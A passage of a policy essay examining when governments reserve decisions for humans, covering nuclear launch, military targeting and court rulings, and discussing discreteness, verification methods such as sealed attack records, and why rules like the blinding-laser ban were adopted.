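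The evidence supports oversight by tested reviewers much more than it supports a general rule that some human must approve. Judges in Dane County and Virginia rejected many recommendations, a few judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues beat the algorithm, and West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. One could argue from these results that Green is too pessimistic about people, since an agency could choose better reviewers or train the ones it has. But most of the judges who overrode the algorithm made the results worse, and nobody would have known which ones without measuring their decisions.

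Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to require human approval. A reviewer can give a defendant a hearing, or take responsibility for the result, without making the decision more accurate. This is a fair point about courts, where the judge hears the defendant and has to give reasons. It is much less convincing for a targeting officer who never meets the people affected, and whose approval may mainly protect the commander who set the rules.

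A more practical objection is that removing the oversight rule would not remove the tool. If an army is going to use targeting software anyway, a weak check may still save some lives, as the reviewer in the error model did by rejecting 20 of 100 wrongful targets. Green's proposal avoids this problem only if the institution that must approve the software is willing to reject it. Military secrecy and the pressure of war make rejection less likely for a targeting system than for a bail tool, which a county can test for a year before deciding whether to keep it.

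Armies could still meet his demand for evidence. In a training exercise, they could mix cases with known answers in with the real ones, including people the software had wrongly marked, and count how many errors the reviewers caught and how many correct results they rejected. They could then repeat the exercise at the pace of a real campaign. If officers caught half of the planted errors with ten minutes per case and almost none with 20 seconds, commanders could no longer claim that a 20-second approval was a safeguard.

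## Whether it helps that the decision is a single, identifiable act

Governments may find it easier to reserve a decision for humans if it is discrete, meaning a single, identifiable act by an identifiable person. A president's order to launch nuclear weapons is discrete in this sense, whereas an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a target list is taking one small step in a long process.

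Some officials who worked on the American nuclear policy believe something close to this. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that he and his colleagues spent a lot of time looking for military decisions, other than the use of nuclear weapons, that should definitely stay under human control, but found nothing "really clear".

### Scoring six decisions

Discreteness can be broken down into four questions:

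- Does the decision happen at one moment?
- Does one person have the authority to make it?
- Is it rare?
- Is there a clear line between preparing the decision and making it?

The table gives two points for yes, one for partly and none for no.

| Decision | One moment | One person | Rare | Clear line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch (United States) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Criminal sentence | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
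| Civil judgment by one judge | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Award by one arbitrator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Single planned attack | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Targeting campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nuclear launch fully qualifies as a single, identifiable act because the president alone gives the order, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The order also needs no written reasons, so it is easy to distinguish from the advice that precedes it. The decision would be harder to identify in a system like the Soviet Perimeter, because it could be either the leaders' order to switch the system on or the duty officer's later order to launch.

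A judge announces a sentence in court at a particular time, but courts pass sentences every day. The line between preparing and deciding is only partly clear, because a risk score in the background report can become one of the judge's reasons. The line is even less clear for civil judgments and arbitral awards, where the written reasons are a large part of the decision. As the Quebec judge who annulled an arbitrator's award pointed out, writing reasons can change the writer's mind, so drafting is part of the decision as well as preparation for it.

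Attacks score low on this criterion because armies split the decision between many people. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO chooses a target in a planned operation. The alliance's governing council first decides which kinds of target its forces may consider. Analysts then find and describe candidates, and reviewers check the intelligence and whether each candidate is a lawful target. Commanders rank and approve the targets, and the crew confirms before firing that it has found the right one. Sari concludes that target selection is "not a single decision point". A single attack still has an approval and a moment of firing, so it scores some points. A campaign repeats the process thousands of times, often shortened for targets that appear unexpectedly.

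The ranking fits the record at both ends. The United States and China publicly reserved the launch decision for humans, and no comparable agreement requires a person to choose every target in a campaign. But this is weak support for the hypothesis, because it is easy to give a decision a high score when its outcome is already known. The result also depends on the question about rarity. Without it, nuclear launch would score only one point more than a criminal sentence.

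### The same decision, treated differently

A better test is to compare cases in which different rules govern the same decision, because the fact that the decision is a single, identifiable act can't explain why the rules differ.

Biden and Xi reserved the launch decision for humans in a statement in Lima, but the American bill that would have banned funding for an autonomous launch died in committee. Four months after the statement, *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2025) was still calling for a law on human oversight, which it described as "essential but insufficient". The comparison is imperfect because the bill also covered the selection of nuclear targets, but the launch decision was a single, identifiable act in both cases. That does not seem to be enough to produce a binding rule.

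Attitudes to the launch decision also changed, although the decision itself stayed the same. In mid-2021 McGuire suggested that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. He recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. The Pentagon included a promise of human involvement in its 2022 review of nuclear policy "almost because they had bigger fish to fry". McGuire's account suggests that the American promise succeeded partly because few people thought it mattered. Britain and France made similar promises in 2022, and China joined the Lima statement in 2024.

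Judges and arbitrators are a closer comparison. A civil judgment and an arbitral award score the same on all four questions, but California's SB 574 bans arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI and places no new duty on judges. The legislature put the stricter rule on private arbitrators, although even the head of the American Arbitration Association, which offers an AI arbitrator, has said that courts "should always have humans in the loop" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 574 (Umberg)*, 2026).

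Another provision of the same California law fits the hypothesis even less well. The final text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 574* (2026), also says that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". This binding rule reserves many acts rather than one, since practising law includes interviewing clients, negotiating, drafting and arguing in court, often by several lawyers over several years.

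In Geneva, naming a single, identifiable act may have been a disadvantage. The American and Russian delegations reportedly had one specific step removed from the draft text, a human check of AI-selected targets before a strike, while the vaguer requirement for "control" and "judgment" remained. A rule about a single act is easier to understand, but a government that doesn't want to be restricted can also see more easily what it would lose.

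### From "use nuclear weapons" to "major military actions"

Comparing the Lima and Shenzhen statements also tests the hypothesis, because the second covers a much less discrete kind of decision. "Use nuclear weapons" describes an act that is hard to confuse with anything else. "Major military actions", the phrase Scott Bessent used after Shenzhen, has no clear boundary. An AI system could order 40 small strikes in one afternoon, each on a single radar, that together destroy a country's air defences. The result would be major even though no single strike was, and it is unclear when a person would have had to step in.

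The agreement took a weaker form as its subject became less like a single, identifiable act. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control for Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that getting "the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting" counted as a win in nuclear diplomacy with China. The two sides' readouts from Lima shared such a sentence, but their accounts of Shenzhen did not.

This fits the hypothesis, but two meetings are very little evidence, and the American president had changed between them. Trump's dislike of international rules on AI may explain the lack of a text just as well.

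The nuclear decision is less clearly a single act after the first order. McGuire expects that commanders would delegate many decisions once a nuclear war had begun. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and destroy the targets on their own. He says no American nuclear weapon works this way today, but planners might see benefits in it 30 years from now. The Lima sentence refers to "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the singular, so one approval by the president would arguably satisfy it.

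### What a single act makes easier

A rule is easier to write when it covers a single, identifiable act. Reserving only the president's order, for instance, avoids having to list which sensors, communications and planning tools may use AI. Some problems of definition remain, however. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that the continuing lack of a shared understanding of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop" hinders the development of standards.

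It is also easier to blame someone for a discrete act. If a president launches nuclear weapons because of a false warning, everyone knows who gave the order. If an army bombs the wrong house, the analyst may have described it badly, a reviewer may have missed the mistake, and the crew may have had no way to discover it, so each of them can blame somebody else.

Reserving a rare act for humans also takes little of their time. McGuire describes the burden of leaving the launch decision to the president as "a very stressful few minutes". A rule requiring ten minutes of human thought per decision would take ten minutes for one nuclear launch, but about 167 hours for 1,000 strikes in a day, or the full working day of 21 officers. This advantage comes from rarity, not from having one moment or one decision-maker. A civil judgment has both, but courts would save a great deal of work if software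 wrote their judgments.

### Influence before and after the act

The main problem with reserving a single act for humans is that the decisive influence may come earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the Lima pledge but argues that it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the nuclear system could give leaders false confidence in the information they use to decide. If a system wrongly reports an attack and leaves contrary evidence out of the president's briefing, the president still makes the decision, but bases it on the system's error.

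SB 574 avoids a similar problem in arbitration by covering "any part" of an arbitrator's decision-making process instead of only the final decision. This makes the rule stricter, but ties it less closely to a single, identifiable act.

Influence can also come after the decision. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) uses the example of a torpedo, which only carries out a moral decision that people made before it left the ship. This view is reasonable for a torpedo heading for a known warship a short distance away, but less convincing for a weapon that spends hours searching for a target. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares control over a weapon to an expert archer's shot. The archer senses the wind and waits for a lull, but the longer the time between the decision and its effect, the more can change. A person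 may therefore make a single, identifiable decision and still have little control over what happens hours later.

### Reserving functions or outcomes instead

Several scholars would therefore look at the whole process instead of one moment. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that analysis of human control should start with how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes human agency as spread across many places and networked systems, and warns against treating this as a simple problem to solve.

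Sari reaches a similar view from the laws of war. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. He divides this duty into four parts:

1. gathering information;
2. assessing how reliable it is;
3. deciding whether this kind of target is lawful;
4. identifying the particular person or object to attack.

In the earlier example of a munition that hunts for radars over a valley, the commander can do the third part before launch by determining that this model of radar is a military target. But nobody can do the fourth part until the munition finds a radar an hour and a half later. Sari concludes that activation is the wrong moment to complete the duty.

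He also argues that the law does not always require a human to do the remaining part. The Red Cross holds that people must make the legal assessments before activation. Sari replies that the particular target is not yet known at that point, so this requirement would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the Red Cross does not claim. His reply seems hasty. If the valley is closed to civilians and the only transmitters there that match the signal are enemy radars, the commander's judgment about the type of target leaves very little room for error. Tight limits on time and area can therefore make an early human decision nearly as good as a later one. Sari's argument is much stronger for a weapon that searches a large or crowded area.

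Another approach does not reserve any particular step for humans. *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out two conditions proposed by Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and at least one person who designs or uses it must properly understand its abilities, its possible effects and the moral issues. These conditions apply to the system as a whole, so a government could not meet them just by adding a button for someone to press. But they could allow a judge to use a risk score without understanding it, as long as a designer at the company that made it did, and a defendant might reasonably want the judge to understand it.

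The most radical alternative is to regulate the outcome. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises of human control create a false sense of security. They suggest that nuclear states agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, and calculate whether their systems stay within it. Nuclear power regulators already use a similar method, tracing the chain of failures that could lead to an accident and estimating how likely each failure is.

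Suppose an AI warning system reports a false attack once every ten years. Backup systems fail to correct the report once in 1,000 times, officers fail to spot the error once in 100 times, and a president who receives the false warning orders a launch once in ten times. Multiplying these figures gives a 1 in 10 million risk of a mistaken launch per year. If the officers come to trust the system and miss one error in ten, the risk rises tenfold to 1 in a million, even though the same people are still in the loop.

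This shows why a rule about who decides is not a rule about safety. The real numbers are hard to find. Nobody can measure how often a president would believe a false warning, and nobody can confirm a risk of 1 in 10 million by waiting for accidents. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify, and that countries may find the calculation infeasible. They would keep the Lima commitment and add safety targets to it.

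An outcome rule alone would also let a sufficiently safe machine decide, which would not satisfy anyone who objects to machine decisions on grounds of dignity.

A more practical option may be to divide a process into several acts and reserve more than one for humans. SB 574 does this for lawyers. Besides its broad ban on delegating the practice of law, it bars court filings from containing any citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. An army could require one named officer to confirm that each target is lawful and another person to confirm its identity just before the strike. NATO's targeting process already includes both steps, though Sari notes that an army could in principle delegate either to a machine.

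## Whether outsiders can see that the rule is kept

If an army handed one of those checks to a machine, people outside it might never find out. A drone strike looks the same from the ground whether an operator or a program chose the target. A missile leaves its silo the same way whether a person or a program ordered the launch. A court order carries the same signature even if the judge never questioned a chatbot's draft. Observability, or how well outsiders can tell whether people are obeying a reservation, is a problem in all three domains.

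The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and that only its control software would differ. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found nothing, engineers could load a different version the next day. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and mounts under the wings. But Altmann does not expect the approximately 40 countries that already own armed drones to give them up soon.

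### What inspectors learn besides compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments that intend to comply with an arms control agreement often still refuse inspections, because inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy in a war. The paper therefore finds that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why agreements are rare, since these governments could otherwise ease that fear by letting inspectors in.

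In their model, one state might secretly develop a new weapon while a rival watches. The rival rewards restraint with concessions and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than under punishment, λ is the chance that an attempt to get the weapon succeeds in a given period, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. *S* is the total the deal saves the two states, which limits the reward the rival can withdraw, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt. The factor δ discounts the future.

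Suppose, in invented units, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.3, *S* is 2 and *k* is 0.2. If the weapon is worth 6, the rival needs about a 70 per cent chance of detecting an attempt; if it is worth 3, about 6 per cent is enough. If it is worth 2, the rival needs no monitoring, because the model assumes that a finished weapon becomes public knowledge and ends the deal. That assumption fits a battleship better than a launch system, which could gain an automatic mode through a software change that nobody abroad notices. The model therefore probably understates how much monitoring a rule reserving launch decisions for humans would need.

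If spying from outside cannot show whether a state is keeping the deal, the state can open its bases to inspectors. It must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that its rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the two states will not reach a deal. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors therefore could never reassure the world that the programmes had ended.

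AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, argues that verification requires states to trust each other when they are highly vulnerable to each other, and that the opportunity for this has passed. Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The two views are closer than they seem, because a state that admits inspectors still has to trust the inspectors' government not to use what they see.

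### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies to find which make this trade-off worst. They looked at how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

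| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects: long-range rockets since 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Modest prospects: nuclear fuel production | Worst prospects: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States wanted inspections of both missile and space-launch sites as part of a freeze on missiles, because the two kinds of rocket looked alike and used the same facilities. The Soviet Union refused. By the 1970s Soviet missiles were in hardened silos while Soviet space rockets still took off from well-known launch sites, so the United States could drop the demand and agree to limits. Peaceful and hostile uses of satellites became harder to distinguish, since a spacecraft that can dock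 with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the worst arms control prospects of any technology. This is an extrapolation, because their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons. They also focus on telling military from civilian technology, while verifying a reservation requires knowing whether a human makes the decision. A satellite photograph can show that a silo contains a military missile, but not whether a person has to order its launch. The good record of missile treaties therefore gives little reason to expect that governments could verify a pledge about who decides.

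Secrecy can also stop governments from negotiating early enough. Canfil argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised 2026) that states hide new technology to keep others from copying it, but this secrecy also prevents them from judging who is ahead. A leading state that thinks its lead is safe sees no reason to accept limits, and by the time it learns that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Only an unusually far-sighted state that suspects its lead will be short would want early limits. Perry World House cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* on a related obstacle, the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new.

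None of these works is about who decides, so applying them to the three domains takes some inference:

| Argument | Nuclear launch | Lethal force | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coe and Vaynman | A pledge without inspections, as long as automation is not tempting | No deal, because speed is tempting and inspectors would need to see the software | Review of published reasons, but resistance to opening up deliberations |
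| Vaynman and Volpe | Limits on missiles, but not on the AI behind them | No limits on capabilities; perhaps rules on behaviour | Little hope of checking a general-purpose chatbot by inspecting it |
| Canfil | Delay, unless the leader expects to lose its lead | Serious talks only after deployment | No reason to wait, since courts are not racing each other |

All three arguments predict trouble for a weapons treaty, so the deadlock in Geneva is not evidence for one over the others. China's conditional support for a binding instrument fits Canfil's account of waiting, but a government that never intended to sign could also offer such support.

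### Doctrine, exercises and crews

Governments can publish their nuclear doctrine, and most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control, but these statements don't reveal how the equipment works. Exercises are somewhat better evidence, because foreign intelligence services can watch parts of them. But a president who practises giving the order shows only that a human route to launch exists, and there could still be an automatic one.

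Two-person procedures, under which no officer can act alone on a nuclear weapon, make it harder to automate a launch secretly because more people would have to know about it or be removed. They are less useful for checking whether a human made the original decision, because crews could not tell a president's order from one that a program had generated with valid codes.

Even insiders can disagree about such a system. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Korobushin and Surikov gave opposite accounts of whether Perimeter could launch without a person. Treaty inspections would not have settled the matter, because they dealt with missiles and warheads. AMC Insights notes that, now that New START has expired, the two largest arsenals are without even that formal monitoring for the first time in decades.

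Congress could send staff with security clearances to compare American launch software with the policy in section 1638, without showing the software to China. Their findings might reassure American legislators, but China would have little reason to believe them.

### Tests, logs and inquiries after a strike

Large-scale testing may reveal an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it virtually impossible to prove that software contains no autonomous option. But they expect that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive trials in autonomous operation, which a state would struggle to hide. Test reports could therefore help to show what a weapon can do, though not which mode its operators chose in a particular attack.

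An inquiry after an attack may not be able to establish whether a human selected the target. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. According to Lawfare, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could carry the technology. Wreckage and witnesses can establish that a drone attacked, but most of the evidence about who or what selected the target is in the control system's records, which belong to the side that used the drone.

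Altmann says armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. Similar records, if the Israeli army had kept them and was willing to release them, could also help with disputes about targeting software, such as how long its officers spent on each name from Lavender.

### Reasons, disclosure and appeal

Courts usually leave more evidence, because judges give written reasons to people with a strong motive to find mistakes. Litigants spotted the errors in the two American federal orders of 2025, and citations of nonexistent cases led to the annulment of the Quebec award. But written reasons reveal careless use of AI much more reliably than they reveal that a judge let AI decide the case and then checked the citations.

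An appeal has the same weakness. Appeal judges can correct a legal error or poor reasoning, but they see only the ruling and the case file, so they can't observe how the judge made up her mind. A disclosure duty would help, although it would depend on the judge's honesty, and California's legislators dropped theirs.

Audit logs would depend less on judges' honesty. A court that gave its judges a single approved chatbot could record what they asked and when. The log might show that a judge requested a complete ruling four minutes before signing it. It would not record anything she did on her own phone. Giving the parties access would also expose her tentative thoughts, which courts keep confidential so that judges can deliberate freely. A court can avoid this by letting a neutral official read the log and report only whether the judge broke the rule. Arms control involves a similar trade-off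 between verification and confidentiality, but rival armies have no official whom both would trust with their secrets.

### Sealed records of an attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way for armies to prove human control later without revealing their tactics at the time. Altmann set out a fuller version in 2024:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
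2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is open to inspection, stores the hash with a time stamp. The station also sends its code to a second glass box on the weapon.
4. An international body collects the hashes, while the army keeps the recordings.
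5. Months later, the body requests the recordings of some attacks and checks that they produce the same hashes.

The body could check attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for a swarm of drones that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control. Random checks could be effective even in a large war. If 1 per cent of 10,000 attacks had no human command, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

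A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the recording since the glass box stored the code. The time stamps show whether the command came before the shot, and the code on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with that control station. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because the software is already widely used.

The hash can't prove that the recording was genuine. An army that fed a staged video into the system would get a valid hash. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. They suggest physical keys that identify the operator and commander, but someone else could borrow a key. A drone that the army never registered would leave no hash. Altmann says that methods of cheating and weapons that destroy themselves when they hit a target still need systematic study.

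Sealed records also can't show that the operator exercised judgment, since a reflexive click produces just as valid a hash as a careful decision. But investigators could see from the recording that the operator had looked at the picture for only two seconds, which would at least be evidence that the approval was only nominal.

Better technology may not remove the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on satellites and AI, warns that tools which improve monitoring do not always make agreements easier to reach. Using a hypothetical US–China agreement on declaring large AI training runs, an article in War on the Rocks argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Measures that protect secrets leave some uncertainty, and domestic opponents can then demand more assurance. Sealed records could have the same problem. The hashes hide an army's tactics,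 but a sceptic would still ask about unregistered drones, and checking for those would take wider inspections.

The scheme would be of little use for nuclear launch, because investigators would examine the records only after the missiles had landed. Courts could adapt it by having a judge write down a provisional outcome and seal it before opening the software's draft. The seal would prove that she wrote the note before opening the draft, but not that she wrote it without help from another chatbot.

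### Agreement without checking, and obedience without it

Governments agreed to keep launch authority with humans before they agreed on other rules that would be easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman offer one explanation, which is that a deal needs little monitoring when the temptation to cheat is low. They exclude the case of a state that does not want the weapon anyway, because no deal is then necessary. The Lima pledge may be close to that case.

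A less flattering explanation is that the governments accepted the pledge because nobody could check it. A government that might want to automate launch in 20 years loses little by signing a pledge that has no inspections. Both explanations fit what happened in Lima. If one side offered to exchange technical descriptions of how each keeps a person in control, the other's response would help show which explanation is right. A government with no interest in automation would have less reason to refuse, though it might still fear exposing its command system.

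Vaynman, in a book on arms control, adds that political uncertainty at home can lead states that had relied on informal understandings to hedge with lightly monitored agreements. The Lima meeting fits this argument, since Biden was about to leave office when he met Xi, but a single meeting is weak evidence for it.

Some evidence suggests that duties outsiders can check are harder to agree on. The final Geneva text no longer included the reference to traceability or the human check of AI-selected targets, either of which could have left a record for investigators to request. But both were also extra restrictions, so the governments that opposed them may have objected to the restrictions themselves rather than to being checked. California's law is evidence against the pattern. It requires lawyers to verify their citations, which any opponent can check by looking them up, and legislators passed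 it unanimously.

States can obey a rule even when outsiders cannot check that they do. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has any compliance measures. Rules have also failed when violations were easy to see. The think tank CNAS (2022) contrasts the success of the laser ban with the failure to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Military usefulness probably explains more of the difference than monitoring does.

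Evidence of a breach matters most when someone can act on it. A litigant who finds an invented case in a ruling can ask a court to set the ruling aside, whereas the UN investigators in Libya could publish an allegation but not compel anyone to hand over the drone's records. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour where they cannot verify capabilities, and accept that they can respond only after the damage is done. Courts already work this way, and an appeal can often correct a bad ruling. After an unlawful strike, an inquiry can punish the people responsible and perhaps deter the next one. After a mistaken nuclear launch, proof that no human gave the order would come too late to help.

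## Cost, vetoes and who writes the rule

Outsiders can't check compliance with either the nuclear pledge that governments accepted or the autonomous weapons treaty that they refused, so observability alone does not explain which reservations succeed. There are four other plausible explanations: the parties lose little by agreeing, only a few of them can block the rule, the people who must obey it write it themselves, or the instrument is too weak to be worth refusing. The ban on blinding lasers is a good test of all four, because states adopted it in 1995 under the same consensus rule that has held up the autonomous weapons treaty.

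### Four explanations for what gets adopted

Research on treaties most strongly supports the explanation that states accept these commitments because they require little change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties and that this takes little enforcement, but argue that this is largely because states sign treaties that require little of them. They call an agreement deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have behaved without it. By this measure, the Lima statement is very shallow.

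The Lima statement also required no concession from Washington or Beijing. Washington had pressed Beijing for months to hold talks on nuclear arms, which might have led to limits on China's growing arsenal. Official talks resumed briefly in November 2023 and then stalled, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. A year later the two governments agreed on the sentence about human control. After Shenzhen, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

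Judges also give up little under a rule that reserves rulings for judges. The idea that parties accept rules when they have little to give up would be weaker if they often refused rules that required no sacrifice, or accepted rules that required a large one. There is one example of the first kind: Congress did not enact a ban, proposed in 2023, on funding autonomous nuclear launches.

The veto explanation holds that a rule is harder to adopt when more people can block it. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* recounts how campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt. They soon won treaties in forums where one state could not block the text. The weapons were the same, so the change of forum probably mattered. But the United States, Russia and China never joined those treaties, so avoiding a state's veto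 does not ensure that the state will accept the rule. A binding rule from a body with many vetoes, or a failure between only two parties, would count against this explanation. Shenzhen comes close to the second case, because agreement there, as in Lima, needed only two presidents, yet they produced no joint text on military AI.

According to the authorship explanation, people accept rules they write themselves because they can leave out whatever would hurt them. The Judicial Council of California, for example, wrote its own rule and standard on generative AI while lobbying against a bill that would have imposed outside rules on the courts.

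But outsiders have restricted judges in France and Virginia, and California's legislators have restricted arbitrators. Even when courts regulate themselves, senior judges are often setting rules for more junior ones. The Kerala High Court's ban on AI rulings applies to district courts, and Wisconsin's highest court limited how trial judges use risk scores. Most of the burden of those rules falls on judges who did not write them.

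The weak-instrument explanation is easy to confuse with the low-cost one. Cost is what the parties give up if they obey, while weakness means that little happens if they disobey. A government that promised in a press release to scrap its best weapon would give up a lot by complying, but nobody could enforce the promise. The best evidence for the weak-instrument explanation is that Congress enacted a policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons after letting the funding ban lapse. The explanation would lose support if governments rejected weak texts, or accepted strong ones when a weaker option was available. The United States did the first in 2025, when it voted against a non-binding UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. California's legislators did the second when they unanimously chose a statute for arbitrators, although they could have issued advice.

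### How states banned blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using laser weapons against people was illegal. A few states interested in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later negotiations. The conference only asked governments to take care when they developed new weapons.

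The Red Cross then held four expert meetings on the technology, the injuries and the law. It had to answer the argument that blinding soldiers was better than killing them. The CCW's parties were planning their first review conference, mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden pressed them to leave room for a new protocol. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding with lasers, and only the United States opposed having a protocol at all.

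That spring the weapons began to look like a real prospect. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair as a way to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind someone up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in July to support a ban.

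On 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and supported negotiations. According to William Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995), this reversed a 22-year-old policy. The review conference opened in Vienna three weeks later. The chairman set aside four half-days for lasers, and the parties adopted the protocol on 13 October.

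### Why the laser ban passed

The consensus rule did not stop the laser ban, so vetoes alone can't explain the deadlock over autonomous weapons. The Vienna conference's other main task was to strengthen the landmine protocol, but SIPRI notes that it completed only the work on lasers. The same states considered both subjects in the same three weeks and under the same rule, but armies already relied on landmines and not on blinding lasers.

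The United States still gave up its rifle-mounted laser programme because of the ban, and the Pentagon ordered the Army to end it on 5 October. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, the United States kept the lasers it valued most, those used for targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices, because it had made its support for the ban conditional on sparing them.

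The Red Cross warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so rich armies could expect to face it soon. Human Rights Watch argues that this prospect also helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. A military can therefore lose little by giving up a useful weapon, provided that its rivals give it up too.

It also mattered who wrote the rule. The protocol's definition of the banned weapon closely follows Perry's announcement. A few of the states most concerned agreed on the most controversial article in private on 3 October and presented it as the only possible compromise. The United States and Russia had similar influence over the Geneva text on autonomous weapons in 2026, but they used it to remove provisions and still refused a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

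The weak-instrument explanation fits this case poorly, because the parties adopted a binding treaty, though they kept its contents modest. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The final text bans the use and transfer of the weapons. It doesn't prevent states from developing or stockpiling them, and it has no inspections or sanctions, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out.

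### Whether the reasons carry over

*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) combines two historical studies into a list of 12 conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Among them are that the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, that the ban is narrow and clear, and that others can identify violations. Only one of the 12, an active civil society, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. The rest are irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable.

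Several of these conditions concern what armies would lose under a ban. Armies that gave up permanently blinding lasers could still use lasers to kill, or dazzlers to blind people temporarily. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons have no such substitute where a person could not survive or could not react fast enough. Armies also already own many autonomous weapons. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) lists anti-radiation missiles, some anti-armour weapons and point-defence systems as examples under the usual definition. The United States spent $18 billion on research into unmanned systems between 2016 and 2020 (Heller 2023), though not all of these would be autonomous weapons.

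Human Rights Watch accepts that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons is even more urgent. That may be a good reason for states to want a ban, but it doesn't show that they will accept one. States that own a weapon have more to lose by giving it up if it could transform warfare.

The opposition is also broader than it was in 1995. Russia had spoken in favour of a laser ban, so no state openly objected once the United States changed its position. In 2026 the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, so a similar change by the United States would still leave Russia and Israel opposed.

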